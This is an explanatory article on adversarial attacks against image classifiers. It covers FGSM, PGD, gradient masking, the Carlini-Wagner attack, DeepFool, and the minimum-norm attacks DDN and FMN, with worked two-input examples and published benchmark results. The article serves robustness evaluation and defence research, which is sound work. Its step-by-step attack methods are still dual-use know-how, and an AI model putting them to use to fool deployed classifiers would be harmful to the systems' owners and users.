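# Adversarial attacks that tune the perturbation bound or work without gradients

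## What iterative gradient attacks do, and their two limits

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that an attacker has changed slightly so that a machine learning model misclassifies it. Researchers call the change a perturbation, and people often cannot see it. In a well-known demonstration from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted the pixels of a photograph from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, by about one brightness level out of 256, and the network GoogLeNet then put the picture in a different class.

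Some people study adversarial inputs because they expect real attackers, such as spammers and malware writers. Others want to know how badly a system can fail, which random testing measures poorly. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that if a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure. An attack searches for the failure directly.

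Most attacks on neural networks use the gradient, which measures how the model's output responds to a small change in each pixel. They change the image in small steps along the gradient and keep the total change within a fixed limit. The attacker must therefore choose the limit in advance and be able to compute a useful gradient. Each method in the later sections removes at least one of these requirements.

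### Norms and the margin

Let x be the original image, written as a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, and let y be its true class. The perturbation is δ, so the attacked image is x + δ. Four norms are commonly used to measure the size of δ. The ℓ0 norm counts the entries that changed (it is not a true norm, despite the name). The ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of the changes, the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of δ, and the ℓ∞ norm is the size of the largest single change. For δ = (0.3, −0.4, 0), these are 2, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4.

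Attackers usually limit the perturbation to a bound, ε. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour pictures in ten classes, a common choice is an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255, which lets every pixel value change by up to 8 on a 0–255 brightness scale. The norm affects what the perturbation looks like. In *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) computed perturbations against the image network VGG-19. Under ℓ∞ the change was spread over all the pixels, and as p fell towards 1 it became concentrated in a few.

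None of these norms exactly describes what a real attacker can do. Carlini and colleagues defend them as a well-defined test and argue that a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks too.

An attacker also needs a number for how close the model is to a mistake. A classifier gives every class j a raw score f(x, j) and predicts the class with the highest score. The margin is the score of the true class minus the best score among the others:

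m(x) = f(x, y) − max f(x, j), taken over all classes j ≠ y

The margin is positive when the model is right and negative when it is wrong. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the margin is zero. In *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021) minimize the margin directly.

This is the untargeted case, where any wrong class counts as a success. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the class and reduces the highest score among the other classes minus the chosen class's score. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) added a targeted attack for ImageNet in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* because untargeted attacks on that dataset can produce uninteresting errors, such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another.

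### From one step to many

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step. Let J(x, y) be the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class. FGSM sets

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y))

where ∇J is the gradient with respect to the image and "sign" turns each of its entries into +1, −1 or 0. Every pixel moves by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Against a linear model no other perturbation within the same ℓ∞ bound does more damage, because each pixel can use its whole allowance without taking anything from the others. The effects add up. With n weights of average size a, the output shifts by ε·a·n, which grows with the number of pixels although ε does not.

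Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same method to work on them. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised the error rate of a simple softmax classifier to 99.9% and that of a maxout network, which is nonlinear, to 89.4%.

A network is still only roughly linear, and the slope at the starting point can mislead over a long step. Kurakin and colleagues therefore took many small steps and recomputed the gradient after each one. They called this the basic iterative method (BIM). Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) studied in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, uses the same update:

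xₜ₊₁ = clip( Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇J(xₜ, y)) ) )

Each round has three operations:

1. Step: move every pixel by the step size α in the direction that raises the loss.
2. Project (Π): if the total change has left the ε-ball, the set of images within ε of the original, bring it back to the nearest point inside. Under ℓ∞ this means resetting any pixel that has moved by more than ε to the limit. Under ℓ2 it means shrinking the whole perturbation until its length is ε.
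3. Clip: reset any pixel value below 0 or above 1 to the nearest valid value. Since the original image is valid, clipping can only reduce a change, so the result stays inside the ball.

For an ℓ2 bound, the attacker usually divides the gradient by its length instead of taking the sign of each component. Kurakin and colleagues moved each pixel by one brightness level per step and took ten steps for a bound of 8 levels.

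BIM and PGD are nearly identical, except that BIM starts from the original image and PGD from a random point in the ball. The random start lets an attacker run PGD several times and keep the best result. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of five images per dataset. The runs ended at many different points but with very similar losses, so they conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss would do much better than PGD.

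Their CIFAR-10 results show how much the extra steps strengthen the attack. They trained a network on PGD examples to make it resist them, a defence known as adversarial training. It classified 87.3% of clean images correctly. At a bound of 8 levels, its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps. Testing with FGSM alone would have overestimated the network's accuracy under 20-step PGD by about ten percentage points.

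### A worked example with two inputs

The geometry is easier to see in a model with two inputs and two classes. Let x = (0.5, 0.5) and let the margin be linear, with gradient (3, 4) and the value 1 at the start:

m(x + δ) = 1 + 3δ₁ + 4δ₂

To push the margin below zero, the attacker moves against the gradient. The gradient has length √(9 + 16) = 5, so the ℓ2 step direction is (−0.6, −0.8). With a step size of 0.2, the first step gives δ = (−0.12, −0.16).

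With an ℓ2 bound of 0.1, the projection halves the first step to (−0.06, −0.08). The margin is 1 − 0.18 − 0.32 = 0.5, so the attack fails. Further steps do not help, because each one moves along the same line and the projection returns it to the same point. With a bound of 0.3, the projection leaves the first step unchanged. The second step increases the length to 0.4, and the projection reduces it to 0.3, giving δ = (−0.18, −0.24). The margin is 1 − 0.54 − 0.96 = −0.5, so the attack succeeds.

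The size of the smallest perturbation that works lies between the two bounds. For a linear margin, it can be calculated exactly from the dual norm of the gradient, which is the most that a perturbation of size 1 in the original norm can lower the margin. The dual of the ℓp norm is the ℓq norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1, so ℓ2 is its own dual, and ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are duals of each other.

A lemma in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (2020) covers the general case: within a bound ε, a linear score can fall by ε times the dual norm of its weights and no further. The margin therefore reaches zero when ε equals the starting margin divided by the dual norm. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) gives the matching closed form for the perturbation itself, for every p from 1 upwards. For the two-input model the results are these:

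| Norm of the perturbation | Dual norm of (3, 4) | Smallest change | Perturbation that reaches the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | largest entry: 4 | 1/4 | (0, −0.25) |
| ℓ2 | length: 5 | 1/5 | (−0.12, −0.16) |
| ℓ∞ | sum of entries: 7 | 1/7 | (−0.143, −0.143) |

These perturbations bring the margin exactly to zero, so the attacker must go slightly further to cause a misclassification. The ℓ∞ row has the smallest number because an ℓ∞ bound lets both inputs move by the full amount, so their effects, 3 and 4, add up. An ℓ1 bound limits the total change across both inputs, so the attacker does best to change only the input with the steeper slope. The dual-norm rule does not cover ℓ0, but here changing one input is enough.

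Deep networks are not linear, but Franceschi and colleagues found that the decision boundaries of image networks are close to flat near ordinary images. There, the gradient at the nearest boundary point takes the place of (3, 4), and the margin divided by the dual norm of its gradient estimates the distance to the boundary.

### What a fixed bound leaves open

PGD tests only whether the model fails within a given bound. In the two-input example, it finds no failure at 0.1 and finds one at 0.3, so from those results alone the smallest change could be 0.11 or 0.29. A second model with the same starting margin and the gradient (0, 4) gives the same two results, although it is more robust and needs an ℓ2 change of 0.25. The attacker can run PGD again at 0.2 and keep halving the interval, but each run is a full attack, and the search must be repeated for each image because the distance varies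 between images.

There are thus two different problems, and Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) sort gradient attacks by them in *AttackBench*, a benchmark of such attacks. A fixed-budget attack solves

minimise m(x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε and x + δ in [0, 1]ᵈ

PGD as described above raises the cross-entropy loss instead of lowering the margin, with the same aim. A minimum-norm attack swaps the objective and the constraint:

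minimise ‖δ‖ₚ subject to m(x + δ) < 0 and x + δ in [0, 1]ᵈ

The fixed-budget problem suits testing a stated claim. If a defence's designers claim robustness to ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5, Carlini and colleagues hold that an attacker must stay within that bound to refute them. Solving the fixed-budget problem also yields examples that the model misclassifies with confidence, whereas a minimum-norm attack stops just past the decision boundary. However, a minimum-norm attack finds a distance to the boundary for each image, and Pintor and colleagues stress that one run therefore gives the model's accuracy at every bound. Some attacks find this distance by raising and lowering ε as they run.

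The usual measures follow from these distances. The success rate at ε is the share of attacked images that the model misclassifies after a change of size at most ε. Robust accuracy at ε is the share it still classifies correctly. Suppose an attack on five images finds smallest changes of 0 (the model was wrong from the start), 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6. At ε = 0.2 the attack has succeeded on three images, so the success rate is 60% and robust accuracy is 40%.

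Robust accuracy equals the clean accuracy, here 80%, when ε is 0. As ε grows, it drops at each image's perturbation size until it reaches zero at 0.6. A fixed-budget attack measures robust accuracy at a single ε. The median perturbation size, here 0.2, is the bound at which the attack has succeeded on half the images.

Success rates from different papers aren't always comparable, because some researchers attack only the images that the model gets right. Robust accuracy is then the clean accuracy times one minus the success rate. For example, if a model has 90% clean accuracy and the attack succeeds on 40% of the images it gets right, its robust accuracy is 54%. The five-image example counts the initial error as a success, so robust accuracy there is one minus the success rate.

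All these figures overstate the model's robustness by an unknown amount. A weak attack finds distances that are too large, so measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true value.

### What the attacker can see, and what it costs

Gradients matter because most other directions are less effective at changing the prediction. Franceschi and colleagues showed that, for a typical linear classifier with d input entries, random noise must be about √d times as long in ℓ2 as the best perturbation before it changes the prediction. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 entries, so the factor is roughly 55.

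Computing a gradient takes knowledge of the model's structure and weights, and attackers do not always have it. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, divides attacks of this kind into white-box and black-box in its taxonomy. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, divide the black-box side again according to what the model returns. That makes three levels of access:

- A white-box attacker knows the whole model. In the two-input example this attacker reads off the gradient (3, 4).
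- A score-based attacker sees the output score of every class. This attacker can raise the first input by 0.01, watch the margin go from 1 to 1.03, and infer a slope of 3.
- A label-only attacker sees just the predicted class. Near x this attacker learns nothing from small changes, since the label flips only when a change crosses the boundary.

An attacker at either of the last two levels can also train a surrogate model and attack it with gradients. The resulting adversarial examples often fool the real target too.

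The amount of computation also depends on the level. A forward pass runs the model on one input and counts as one query. A backward pass computes the gradient and requires a forward pass first. FGSM needs one of each, and 20 steps of PGD need 20 of each. The strongest PGD attack that Mądry and colleagues ran on their MNIST network took 100 steps from each of 20 starting points, or 2,000 passes of each kind per image. Cinà and colleagues warn against comparing attacks by their number of iterations, because some attacks run restarts or parameter searches inside a single iteration.

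An attacker without access to the model's internals has to rely on forward queries, and the model's owner may limit them. At the time of Chen and colleagues' paper, Google's image-recognition service allowed 1,800 requests a minute. They also note that a service could treat a burst of near-identical images as fraud. Because queries are limited and a label-only attack keeps shrinking its perturbation with more of them, they report the median perturbation size after a given number of queries, such as 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000.

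### Gradient masking

Even with full access to a model, an attacker may find its gradients useless although adversarial examples exist nearby. This is called gradient masking, and a designer can cause it unintentionally. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) mentions one way this can happen, through the softmax, the function that turns raw scores into probabilities.

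Suppose the designer of the two-input model multiplies both class scores by 1,000 before the softmax. Every prediction stays the same, so there is still an adversarial example just beyond an ℓ2 distance of 1/5. But the margin at x is now 1,000, so the probability of the true class is 1/(1 + e^−1000), which a computer rounds to exactly 1. The loss is then −log 1 = 0, and its gradient is (0, 0). PGD with a bound of 0.3, started at x, never moves, so the model looks robust at a bound where it failed before the scaling.

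In this case, the attacker can simply lower the margin instead of raising the loss. The gradient is then (3000, 4000), which points the same way as (3, 4). An attacker who sees only the probabilities is worse off, because the probabilities read as 1 and 0 almost everywhere on the near side of the boundary. The label still flips in the same place, so a label-only attack is unaffected.

Gradient masking was common among published defences. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, and found that seven relied on it. Their new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other in part. Some defences masked gradients by using operations that have no derivative, others by adding randomness when classifying, and others by running such long chains of computation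 that the gradient vanished or exploded.

Athalye and colleagues also list signs that a model's gradients are misleading an attack: FGSM succeeds more often than an iterative attack, random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss, or a larger bound does not raise the success rate. With no bound, every attack should reach 100% success, since moving each pixel by at most 0.5 can turn any picture uniformly grey. The two-input model with scaled scores fails this last check because PGD started at x never moves, whatever the bound.

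Gradient-free attacks can also test for gradient masking. They use less information than white-box attacks, so they should do worse. Carlini and colleagues (2019) therefore treat a gradient-free attack that beats a white-box one as strong evidence of masking. The test can miss masking in models that add randomness to their answers, because these models also defeated the gradient-free attacks available at the time.

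## The DDN attack, which raises and lowers the bound at every step

PGD can project any image back inside the ball, but no formula gives the nearest image that a deep network misclassifies. Early minimum-norm attacks therefore turned the misclassification condition into a penalty and needed a long search to set its weight. Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), an attack from 2018, uses no penalty and takes gradient steps as PGD does. At every step, it lowers the bound ε if the model misclassifies the current image and raises it otherwise.

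### The Carlini-Wagner attack and its constant

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) introduced an ℓ2 attack that remained the strongest for several years. Carlini and Wagner designed it to test defensive distillation, a defence that trains one network with a softened softmax, then trains a second network of the same shape on the first one's output probabilities. The defence's designers had reported that it cut attackers' success from 95% to 0.5%, but the new attack succeeded on every image.

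Carlini and Wagner wrote the attack for a chosen target class. The untargeted form, in terms of the margin m, is

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · max(m(x + δ), −κ)

Here c is a positive constant and κ is a confidence setting, normally 0. With κ = 0, the second term equals the margin while the model is right and is zero once the model is wrong, so the attack then only has to shrink the perturbation. A larger κ makes the attack continue until the wrong class leads by κ. Carlini and Wagner used this to make adversarial examples that also work on other networks.

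Carlini and Wagner write the attacked image as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and search over w. Tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so every pixel stays between 0 and 1. Clipping the pixels after each step instead would interfere with optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next.

They also compared seven ways of writing the misclassification term. On MNIST, with a random target class, the margin gave perturbations with a mean ℓ2 size of 3.47, against 4.35 for cross-entropy, the usual choice until then. When a network is confident, its cross-entropy loss is almost flat near the original image. The gradient of that loss averaged about 2⁻²⁰ there and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example, so a constant large enough to start the search was about half a million times too large by the end.

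Even with the margin, the attacker has to find a suitable c. In the two-input model from the previous section, the best direction is known, so only the length s of the perturbation is open. The margin is 1 − 5s, and until it reaches zero the attack minimises s² + c(1 − 5s). The slope of this expression is 2s − 5c, so the search settles at s = 2.5c. The boundary lies at s = 0.2, which means that any c below 0.08 leaves the input correctly classified. For a linear margin in general, the threshold is

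c = 2m(x) / ‖∇m‖₂²

Both the starting margin and the gradient differ between images, and the threshold differs with them.

A constant that is too large causes a different problem. If the attacker runs plain gradient descent on the two-input model with a learning rate of 0.01 and c = 10, the first step has length 0.01 · 5 · 10 = 0.5, which is 2.5 times the 0.2 needed. Beyond the boundary, only the size term acts. It shortens the perturbation by 2% per step, so the search takes about 45 steps to get back to 0.2. In a deep network, the long first step may also have gone in a poor direction.

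Carlini and Wagner saw both effects on MNIST. Below c = 0.1 the attack rarely succeeded, and above 1 it always succeeded but with larger perturbations. They therefore use binary search to find the smallest c that works, rerunning the whole optimisation for each value. When they compared loss terms, they tried 20 values of c per attack, with 10,000 steps for each.

One search for the whole dataset would not be enough, because the best constant varies widely between images. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) ran the attack on MNIST for *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* and found that the best constant ranged from 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) to 2⁵ (32) across images. Adversarially trained networks often needed higher values than ordinary ones. The threshold formula suggests that this is because their margins are usually flatter, which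 makes the squared gradient length in the denominator smaller.

### DeepFool's linear approximation

An older attack has no constant to search for. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, treat the network as linear around the current image, jump to the point where the linear version has a margin of zero, and repeat from there:

δ ← δ − m(x + δ) · ∇m / ‖∇m‖₂²

With many classes, DeepFool makes this estimate for each rival class and moves toward the nearest boundary. When the label changes, it stops and multiplies the perturbation by 1.02 to move the input clear of the boundary. In the two-input model, one step gives the exact answer, (−0.12, −0.16), and the extra 2% brings the margin to −0.02.

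On one CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool took 1.1 seconds per image, while the penalty method that Szegedy and colleagues had used in the first work on adversarial images took more than 50. DeepFool's perturbations were also slightly smaller. But DeepFool stops at the first boundary point it reaches, and a curved boundary may be closer to the image somewhere else. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that DeepFool is greedy and does not guarantee the smallest perturbation.

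### One step of DDN

DDN keeps searching after it has crossed the boundary. It starts with δ = 0 and ε = 1 and repeats six operations for a fixed number of steps:

1. Gradient: compute the gradient of the cross-entropy loss at the current image. In a targeted attack, use the target class as the label and reverse the sign.
2. Normalise: scale the gradient to length α, the step size.
3. Step: add the scaled gradient to δ.
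4. Move the bound: if the model misclassified the image before this step, multiply ε by 1 − γ. Otherwise multiply it by 1 + γ.
5. Rescale: lengthen or shorten δ until its ℓ2 length is exactly ε.
6. Clip: reset pixel values that have left the range from 0 to 1. The attack can also round every value to one of the 256 brightness levels here.

At the end DDN returns the smallest perturbation that caused a misclassification along the way. (In the paper's printed listing the rescaled δ does not carry over to the next step. In its text and diagram it does.)

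DDN rescales the perturbation δ to length ε at every step, whereas PGD with an ℓ2 bound only shortens perturbations that exceed the bound. The gradient therefore affects only the direction of δ, and whether its length grows or shrinks depends on the model's prediction, hence the name "decoupled direction and norm". Computing the gradient already requires the forward pass that gives this prediction, so a step takes no more computation than a step of PGD.

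The two-input model shows how the direction improves. Suppose δ is (−0.3, 0). The margin is 0.1, so the model still classifies the input correctly and DDN raises the bound from 0.3 to 0.315. A gradient step of length 0.1 adds (−0.06, −0.08) and gives (−0.36, −0.08), which DDN rescales to about (−0.307, −0.068). The margin is now −0.196. If δ had kept its old direction at the new length, the margin would be 0.055.

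Normalising the gradient also removes the difficulty that Carlini and Wagner had with cross-entropy. Gradients of 2⁻²⁰ and 2⁻¹ produce steps of the same length, and there is no constant to balance against them. But a gradient that the computer has rounded to exactly zero has no direction, so the masked version of the two-input model, with scores multiplied by 1,000, would still stop the algorithm as printed.

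### How the bound closes in

At the best point the sphere just touches the decision boundary. The gradient there runs parallel to δ, so further steps no longer turn it, and the perturbation alternates between slightly too long and slightly too short. One cut and one rise together multiply its length by

(1 − γ)(1 + γ) = 1 − γ²

With γ = 0.05 this is 0.9975, so every two steps DDN tries a perturbation 0.25% shorter than before.

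Suppose DDN has reached ε = 0.3 in the two-input model and δ already points in the best direction. The margin is 1 − 5ε, so the distance to the boundary is 0.2.

| Step | Bound ε | Margin | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3000 | −0.500 | cut |
| 7 | 0.2095 | −0.048 | cut |
| 8 | 0.1990 | +0.005 | raise |
| 9 | 0.2090 | −0.045 | cut |
| 10 | 0.1985 | +0.007 | raise |
| 11 | 0.2085 | −0.042 | cut |
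| 43 | 0.2003 | −0.001 | cut |

Eight cuts take the bound just below the distance to the boundary, and the ninth step brings it back to 0.209. The successful bounds then fall slowly, and at step 43 the best one is 0.14% above the true distance. Two steps later the bound is 0.1998, which is too small, so DDN raises it twice in a row and starts descending again from 0.2098. DDN tries a new bound at every gradient step, whereas bisection with PGD would need a complete attack for each bound.

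A larger γ changes the bound faster but in coarser steps. Rony and colleagues chose their value from the way computers store images. With 256 levels per colour value, the smallest possible change is 1/255 in a single value, and rounding turns any single change between 0.5/255 and 1.5/255 into exactly that. To find such a perturbation, DDN must be able to bring ε from 1 to below 1.5/255, or 0.00588, in the K steps available:

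(1 − γ)ᴷ < 0.00588

For K = 100, this requires a γ of about 0.05, though a hundred cuts at exactly 0.05 reach 0.00592, slightly above the limit. They kept this value for all datasets and lowered the step size α from 1 to 0.01 during the run, so that the direction changes a lot at first and slightly at the end.

### Results against Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool

Rony and colleagues published their experiments in 2018 and presented them at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2019. They attacked the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10, on small networks with the same design as Carlini and Wagner's. For ImageNet, they used 1,000 random validation images that the network Inception v3 classified correctly. DDN ran for 100, 300 or 1,000 steps. The full Carlini-Wagner attack tried nine values of c with up to 10,000 steps each, and DeepFool ran for at most 100 steps.

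In the table, the mean covers only successful attacks, while the median covers all images and counts a failed attack as the distance to a uniformly grey image. The times are for all 1,000 images on one GPU. DeepFool has no time listed because the version tested ran on a CPU, one image at a time.

| Dataset | Attack | Success | Mean ℓ2 | Median ℓ2 | Gradients per image | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
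| MNIST | Carlini-Wagner | 100% | 1.396 | 1.412 | 54,007 | 857 s |
| MNIST | DeepFool | 75.4% | 1.969 | 2.291 | 98 | – |
| MNIST | DDN, 100 steps | 100% | 1.456 | 1.451 | 100 | 1.5 s |
| MNIST | DDN, 1,000 steps | 100% | 1.424 | 1.434 | 1,000 | 15 s |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner | 100% | 0.154 | 0.145 | 36,009 | 1,793 s |
| CIFAR-10 | DeepFool | 99.7% | 0.180 | 0.150 | 25 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | DDN, 100 steps | 100% | 0.150 | 0.133 | 100 | 4.7 s |
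| CIFAR-10 | DDN, 1,000 steps | 100% | 0.148 | 0.132 | 1,000 | 48 s |
| ImageNet | Carlini-Wagner | 100% | 0.469 | 0.398 | 21,309 | 127,756 s |
| ImageNet | DeepFool | 98.5% | 0.380 | 0.266 | 41 | – |
| ImageNet | DDN, 100 steps | 99.6% | 0.383 | 0.323 | 100 | 594 s |
| ImageNet | DDN, 1,000 steps | 100% | 0.362 | 0.319 | 1,000 | 5,934 s |

On CIFAR-10, DDN found slightly smaller perturbations than Carlini-Wagner with less than 1/300 as many gradient computations. On ImageNet, it took about 10 minutes, compared with over 35 hours for Carlini-Wagner, and found clearly smaller perturbations. It failed on 0.4% of the images in that time, but succeeded on all of them when run for 300 steps, which took about half an hour.

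On MNIST, however, DDN's mean perturbation was 4% larger than Carlini-Wagner's after 100 steps and still 2% larger after 1,000. On ImageNet, DeepFool had the lowest median, 17% below DDN's best, although it failed on 1.5% of the images. Its mean was also slightly lower than DDN's with 100 steps, but that mean excludes the images on which it failed.

Rounding may explain part of DeepFool's lead. Rony and colleagues rounded DDN's images to 256 levels at every step and mention doing so only for DDN. A perturbation of length 0.266 spread evenly over the 268,203 values of an Inception v3 input would change each value by about 0.0005, a quarter of the change needed to round to a different level.

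Rony and colleagues also gave Carlini-Wagner a budget of 100 steps. They tuned its learning rate and constant separately for each dataset, but used the same DDN settings on all of them. The *Supplementary material for Decoupling Direction and Norm* lists tuned constants from 0.1 on CIFAR-10 to 10 on ImageNet. Carlini-Wagner still found larger perturbations than DDN on all three datasets. On ImageNet, the mean perturbation was 0.986 for the better Carlini-Wagner variant and 0.383 for DDN.

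Results were similar for targeted attacks, which used nine target classes per image on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 100 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the full Carlini-Wagner attack produced perturbations with a mean L2 norm of 0.280, against 0.287 for DDN with 1,000 steps. On ImageNet, DDN had the smaller mean, 0.844 against 0.96, but the second figure comes from Carlini and Wagner's own paper, so the two attacks did not run on the same images. Limiting Carlini-Wagner to 100 steps hurt it most on hard targets. When Rony and colleagues counted only the hardest class for each MNIST image, the 100-step version with a single constant succeeded on 31.7% of images, while DDN with 100 steps succeeded on all of them.

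Rony and colleagues' methods also came first for untargeted attacks in the 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge. Entrants could not see inside the target models, so the team used surrogate models to build its attacks.

DDN handles only the ℓ2 norm, and Pintor and colleagues later extended the moving bound to other norms. In Cinà and colleagues' 2024 benchmark, DDN ranked first among ℓ2 attacks on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) considered DDN when assembling combinations of ℓ2 attacks, but their selection procedure, which rewards what an attack adds to the others, did not pick it.

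### Adversarial training with DDN

DDN is fast enough to use while training a network because it needs only 100 gradients per image, whereas Carlini-Wagner needs tens of thousands. Rony and colleagues ran 100 steps of DDN on each training image, shortened any perturbation that exceeded a maximum length (2.4 on MNIST and 1 on CIFAR-10), and trained only on the resulting images. To save time on CIFAR-10, they first trained the network normally for 200 epochs, or passes through the training data, and then used DDN for 30 more.

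Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, by contrast, uses the image with the highest loss that PGD can find within the bound. Suppose the bound is 1 and a CIFAR-10 image has its nearest adversarial example at a distance of 0.3. PGD would normally go out to a distance of 1, where the loss is higher. Training with DDN uses the example close to 0.3 and aims to push the decision boundary outwards. Rony and colleagues concede that their procedure lacks the theoretical backing of the PGD version, but point out that PGD also only approximates the worst case.

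They tested each network with Carlini-Wagner, DeepFool and DDN and kept the smallest perturbation for each image. Robust accuracy was as follows:

| Dataset and ℓ2 bound | Ordinary training | Mądry and colleagues' network | Training with DDN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1.5 | 40.8% | 67.3% | 87.2% |
| MNIST, 2.0 | 9.2% | 38.6% | 74.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 0.1% | 56.1% | 67.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 0% | 24.4% | 39.9% |

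The DDN-trained network was also slightly more accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images, at 89.0% against 87.3%. On MNIST, some of the perturbations that defeated it were large enough to change the digit itself, in one case making a 0 look like a 6.

The choice of attack strongly affects such figures. With DeepFool alone, the measured accuracy of the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues at a bound of 1.5 would have been 93.1% instead of 67.3%. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool left 38.3% of images correctly classified at a bound of 0.5, while DDN left 0.1%. On the same MNIST network, DDN found a mean perturbation of 1.84 and Carlini-Wagner one of 2.08. Taking the best of the three attacks for each image gave a mean of 1.69, so no single attack found the smallest change every time.

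The table's comparison of the two defences is uneven because Mądry and colleagues trained their networks against ℓ∞ perturbations, while all the tests here limit the ℓ2 norm. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) made a fairer comparison using AutoAttack, a fixed combination of attacks that it introduced. At an ℓ2 bound of 0.5, the DDN-trained CIFAR-10 network kept 66.4% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, about one point less than Rony and colleagues had reported. A network that Engstrom and colleagues had adversarially trained under ℓ2 kept 69.2%. Much of the DDN-trained network's lead over the network of Mądry and colleagues therefore probably came from training under the same norm as the test.

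## The FMN attack, which moves the bound under four norms

DDN relies on the fact that, under the ℓ2 norm, rescaling a perturbation to length ε projects it onto the ball of radius ε, meaning it gives the nearest point of the ball. Under the other norms, rescaling and projecting give different results. Fast Minimum-Norm (FMN), which Pintor and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2021, keeps DDN's moving bound but projects the perturbation instead of rescaling it. It works under ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞.

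### Why rescaling fails under sparse norms

In the earlier two-input model, with margin 1 + 3δ₁ + 4δ₂, the smallest ℓ1 change that reaches the boundary is (0, −0.25), so an attack with ε = 0.25 should be able to reach it. A gradient step of ℓ2 length 0.2 from δ = 0 gives (−0.12, −0.16), whose ℓ1 size is 0.28. Rescaling to 0.25 gives (−0.107, −0.143) and a margin of 0.107. Every later step moves δ in the same direction and every rescaling returns it to the same point, so the margin stays at 0.107. An attack that rescales needs a bound of 0.28 to reach the boundary.

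Projection onto the ℓ1 ball subtracts the same amount from the absolute value of every entry and sets entries smaller than that amount to zero. After the first step it gives (−0.105, −0.145), which is hardly different. But the gap between the two entries grows by 0.04 with each step. On the seventh step the first entry reaches zero, and δ is (0, −0.25).

Rescaling has no effect under ℓ0, because multiplying every entry by a constant leaves the number of changed entries the same. Under ℓ∞, the rescaled perturbation reaches the boundary at a size of 0.16 instead of 1/7 (about 0.143). Pintor and colleagues object more generally that rescaling keeps the attack from exploring nearby perturbations, especially under sparse norms. Like PGD, FMN leaves a perturbation unchanged when it is smaller than ε.

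### One step of FMN

FMN starts from δ = 0 and needs no initial value for ε. Like the Carlini-Wagner attack, it uses the margin as its loss. Each step has five operations:

1. Gradient: compute the margin m and its gradient at the current image.
2. Move the bound: choose a new ε by the rules below.
3. Step: move δ against the gradient by a step of ℓ2 length α, whichever norm the attack is minimising.
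4. Project: bring δ to the nearest point within the new bound.
5. Clip: reset invalid pixel values, as in DDN.

The rule for ε depends on what has happened so far. Until the attack has found an adversarial example, it estimates the distance to the boundary from the dual norm:

ε = ‖δ‖ₚ + m(x + δ) / ‖∇m(x + δ)‖_q

Once FMN has found an adversarial example, it multiplies ε by 1 + γ or 1 − γ, as DDN does. The one difference is that when FMN lowers ε, the new value is never larger than the size of the smallest successful perturbation so far.

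On the two-input model, the first estimate gives the exact distances to the boundary, which are 1/5 under ℓ2, 1/7 under ℓ∞ and 1/4 under ℓ1. A step of length 1 then takes δ to (−0.6, −0.8), and the projection brings it back to (−0.12, −0.16) under ℓ2 or (−0.143, −0.143) under ℓ∞. Both points lie on the boundary. The algorithm as printed would stay there, because it counts an image as misclassified only when the margin is below zero, and each further estimate adds nothing to the bound. DeepFool avoids the same problem by making its perturbation 2% longer.

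Multiplying the class scores by 1,000, which stopped DDN, does not affect the estimate, because the margin and the gradient grow by the same factor.

A curved boundary makes the estimate inaccurate. Suppose the margin is 1 + 3δ₁ + 4δ₂ − 5‖δ‖₂², so that it falls faster as the perturbation grows. The true ℓ2 distance is then 0.171, but the gradient at the original image is still (3, 4), so the first estimate is still 0.2. The model misclassifies the image perturbed by that distance, so FMN lowers the bound. With γ = 0.05, the bound goes through 0.19, 0.1805 and 0.1715 to 0.1629, which is too small, and one increase brings it to 0.1710.

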